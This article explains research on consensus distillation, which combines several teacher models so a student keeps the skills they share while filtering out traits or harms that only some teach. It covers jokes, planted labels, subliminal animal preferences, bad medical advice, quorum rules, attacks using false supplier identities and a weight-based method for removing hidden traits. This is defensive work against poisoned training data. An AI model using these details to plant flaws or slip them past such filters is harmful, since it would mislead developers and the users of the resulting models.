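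The minimum rule gives the advertisement teacher B's probability, 5%. The base-relative rule also gives 5%, because it keeps the base model's probability when teacher B has not raised it. The scores add up to 65% under the minimum rule and 90% under the base-relative rule, so rescaling raises the 5% to 7.7% and 5.6% respectively. The plain mean keeps half of teacher A's increase. With two teachers, the base-relative score is the median of the three models' probabilities, so one extreme teacher can't move it far.

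The minimum rule also raises the joke's probability to 76.9%, higher than in either teacher. Like geometric averaging, it can therefore amplify an unwanted habit that the teachers share.

Rescaling at every token also removes the guarantee for whole answers. Under the minimum rule, an answer's probability is at most a clean teacher's probability for it, divided by the total score at each step in turn. If that total were 65% at each of ten steps, the answer could be up to 74 times as likely as under the clean teacher.

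### Planted prefixes and hidden preferences

In the first experiment, two teachers learned to end every answer with a joke. One also began its answers with the label "Eagle" and the other with "Topaz". A student trained on answers from the minimum rule told the joke in 94.1% of 320 answers and used neither label.

Here, the whole-answer consensus rule abstained on all 64 requests. Each teacher nearly always began with its own label, so no complete answer was plausible under both. The token-level rule could drop the label and continue with the rest of the answer.

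The second experiment used subliminal learning. Both datasets taught the joke, but one also contained number sequences from a model with a preference for pandas, and the other contained sequences from a model with a preference for eagles. With the base-relative rule, the student told the joke in 86.2% of its answers. It named pandas in 103 of 2,000 answers, compared with 92 for the base model, and named eagles slightly less often than the base model. The excess for pandas, 0.55 percentage points, is well within chance.

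Narang and colleagues also tried the rules on two larger models available only through their developers' interfaces. Here the sources were copies of one model with different system prompts, and there was no student. The two sources' excess animal preferences were 64% and 75% for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and 34% and 41% for Kimi K2.6. The base-relative rule reduced the excess to 2.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 1.5% for Kimi K2.6. The minimum rule often had to abstain, because the interfaces returned only short lists of likely tokens and the two sources' lists sometimes had none in common.

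### Bad medical advice

The most demanding test extends the medical experiment described earlier, in which all four teachers learned to identify what a user is asking for. Narang and colleagues repeated it with two and then three harmful teachers out of four. The table shows the number of bad answers out of 80.

| Method | One harmful teacher | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 17 | 19 | 34 |
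| Averaged LoRA add-ons | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Base-relative rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student of the base-relative rule | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The students gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of answers, even when three of the four teachers were harmful. The harmful teachers gave it in 49% to 58% of their own answers. The students identified requests correctly 86.4% to 87.5% of the time, about as often as the teachers, compared with 65.8% for the base model.

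With one harmful teacher, the base-relative rule and the averaged add-ons had rates of bad advice too close to distinguish with 80 answers. Consensus had a clear benefit with three harmful teachers, where the base-relative rule's rate was 32.5 percentage points lower (95% interval 18.75 to 47.5).

The base-relative rule scored lower than the minimum rule on a harder part of the task, picking out details such as times and places (71% to 72%, compared with about 75%).

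When whole-answer consensus assumed a single safe teacher, it gave no bad advice but answered only one or two of the 80 medical questions. When one teacher was harmful and the method assumed three were safe, it answered 78 and gave one bad answer. The method can therefore be useful when most sources are safe, but the developer has to know roughly how many are.

### Why one sound teacher was enough

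Under the base-relative rule, one sound teacher in a group of four is enough to block a harmful change, even though the three harmful teachers would win a majority vote. The harmful teachers raise the probability of the opening words of bad advice, but the sound teacher, which was trained on good answers to the same questions, does not. Because only some of the teachers raise it, the rule uses the base model's probability, and the base model gave only one bad answer in 80.

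Under the minimum rule, the sound teacher can also lower the scores of words in bad advice on its own, but each harmful teacher can do the same to words in good advice by assigning them low probabilities. After rescaling, the probabilities of good and bad advice are therefore closer to equal. This would explain why the minimum rule still gave 13 bad answers with three harmful teachers and 8 with only one.

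The base-relative rule avoids this problem by falling back on the base model whenever the teachers disagree. Its success therefore depended on a well-behaved base model as well as on the sound teacher. If the base model had already given bad advice, the rule would have restored that advice in those cases.

The student can also lose some of the protection. In another experiment, five teachers each learned from a different portion of the harmful medical data and a sixth learned from sound advice. The base-relative rule gave 5 bad medical answers out of 320 when applied directly, compared with 28 for pooled training and 43 for averaged add-ons. The student trained on the rule's output gave 12, and it told the shared joke in 203 answers, compared with 251 when the rule was applied directly. Narang and colleagues warn that the two sets of tests were not fully matched, so distillation may not explain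 the whole difference. The student gave one broadly misaligned answer in 320, so general questions alone would again have missed the bad medical advice.

### Relaxing unanimity

Requiring unanimity discards any skill that even one source fails to teach. When Narang and colleagues removed the joke from one of four datasets, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. A less strict *quorum rule* scores each token by the q-th highest probability among the teachers, so at least q teachers must give it a high probability for it to score well. With q = 3, the rule produced the joke in 104 answers and its student did so in 115, and neither used any teacher's private label.

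In the medical experiment, a quorum of three gave less protection as the number of harmful teachers rose. The combined model gave 1 bad answer out of 80 with one harmful teacher, 13 with two and 36 with three. Three harmful teachers are enough to meet the quorum, and the combined model was then nearly as bad as they were. Its broadly misaligned answers also rose, from 3 to 41 out of 320.

The 13 bad answers with two harmful teachers are more surprising, since two teachers can't meet a quorum of three. But the two sound teachers can't meet it either, so the result depends heavily on how rescaling affects the tokens on which the two pairs disagree.

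*The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes a similar failure in voting. When most models follow instructions that favour the same wrong answer, a vote on their finished answers reinforces it, even if a minority has spotted the error. The paper proposes having the models take turns extending a single answer, so that the minority can insert a correction before the answer is complete.

Requiring every source to agree can still work with more sources. In a small test with eight teachers, each with its own label, the minimum rule produced the joke in 117 of 128 answers and never produced a label. Teachers that gave the joke a low probability usually spread the rest over many alternatives, so the joke still had the highest probability after rescaling. However, a single teacher can block a token by giving it a probability near zero.

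Different wording can also hide agreement. When one teacher introduced its joke with "Joke" and the other with "Humor", the minimum rule produced a labelled joke in only 5 of 128 answers. Narang and colleagues then had each teacher draft several short continuations at every step, and used software that compares meanings to find matches between teachers. Each match added support for the other teacher's wording, which raised the count to 111 without letting through either teacher's private label. The test was easy, because the software reduced each continuation to its label before comparing them. The same technique could also match different versions of an unwanted habit and add support for them.

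### Knowing who the sources are

Consensus distillation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the developer knows which source each example came from. This is realistic for data bought from contractors or licensed from publishers, but much less so for text collected from the web or a ready-made dataset that already mixes the output of several models.

Different supplier names don't prove that sources are independent either. One actor could sell data under several names, and two honest suppliers could generate theirs with the same model. The quorum experiment shows what might happen then. Its three harmful teachers had all trained on one dataset and differed only in their random seeds. The rule counted them as three sources and let their shared flaw through.

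Under a unanimous rule, an attacker can't use false identities to get a harmful change accepted as long as one genuine source opposes it. But a single malicious source can block a useful skill by refusing to support it. If a developer lowers the quorum to prevent this, false identities become more useful to an attacker. Narang and colleagues have not tested attackers who adapt their data to a known consensus rule.

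The sound teachers were also copies trained on one dataset with different seeds, and all four teachers had the same examples of the useful task. The experiment therefore shows that the rule can separate a skill from a harm when their support differs. Narang and colleagues acknowledge it doesn't show that datasets from independent suppliers would provide this difference.

### More support for the benefit than for any harm

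The second premise is the *support margin*. It requires that more sources teach the useful behaviour than teach any single unwanted one. A quorum of q can then work if

(sources teaching the most common harm) < q ≤ (sources teaching the benefit)

In the medical test, three of the four teachers were harmful and all four taught the useful task, so only q = 4 met this condition. A quorum of three let the harm through. A developer can't see how many teachers are harmful or how many teach the useful task before choosing q, and has to estimate both numbers from what the suppliers intended to teach and where their data came from.

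Keeping only what the sources agree on loses its advantage when most of them share a flaw, because an answer can have wide support and still be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), when four models from different families all agreed on an answer, it was right 99.5% of the time on one mathematics benchmark but only 76.9% of the time on graduate-level science questions. Real models have so much in common that a consensus among them could easily preserve a shared bias or blind spot.

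Counting only the datasets that share a particular flaw can also underestimate how many datasets support a harm, because different flaws, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice, can lead to the same broad misalignment.

Useful skills may also fail the condition, especially when the sources are specialists. If only the programming specialist can solve a problem, a consensus rule cannot distinguish this rare skill from a rare flaw and will tend to suppress both. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss, arguing that a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. A developer who wants to keep such skills would need several independent sources for each, which may be expensive or impossible.

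### Finding a hidden trait in the weights

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite assumption in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. They consider a single teacher that has an unknown trait and writes data for many different tasks. They fine-tune a separate student on each task and compare the changes in weights. The tasks require different skills, but the hidden trait should change every student in much the same way, so the changes that the students share most consistently are suspect.

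The method searches for a direction in which the average change is large compared with its variation between tasks. Suppose the trait changes the weights by 1 unit on average, with a variance of 0.01, and a skill changes them by 5 units, with a variance of 4. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, so the trait scores higher even though it changes the weights less.

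Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine animal preferences and ten tasks, including number sequences, code and news summaries. They used nine tasks to find the direction, then removed it from the student trained on the tenth. When they removed it at a suitable strength, the preference disappeared with almost no loss of skill in the tasks they could score. Much stronger edits made the model name the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Such edits can reveal an unknown trait, but the developer then needs a test for that trait to choose the right strength.

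Consensus distillation needs several sources for one task, while Egan and colleagues' method needs one source and several tasks. In consensus distillation, the teachers still acquire hidden traits, and the rule filters them out afterwards. Egan and colleagues' method removes the trait from the student's weights. It always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find, and it depends on the trait affecting every task in a similar way. That is more likely in their experiments because each animal preference came from the same system prompt on all ten tasks. They leave backdoors and other traits that appear only in certain contexts to future work.
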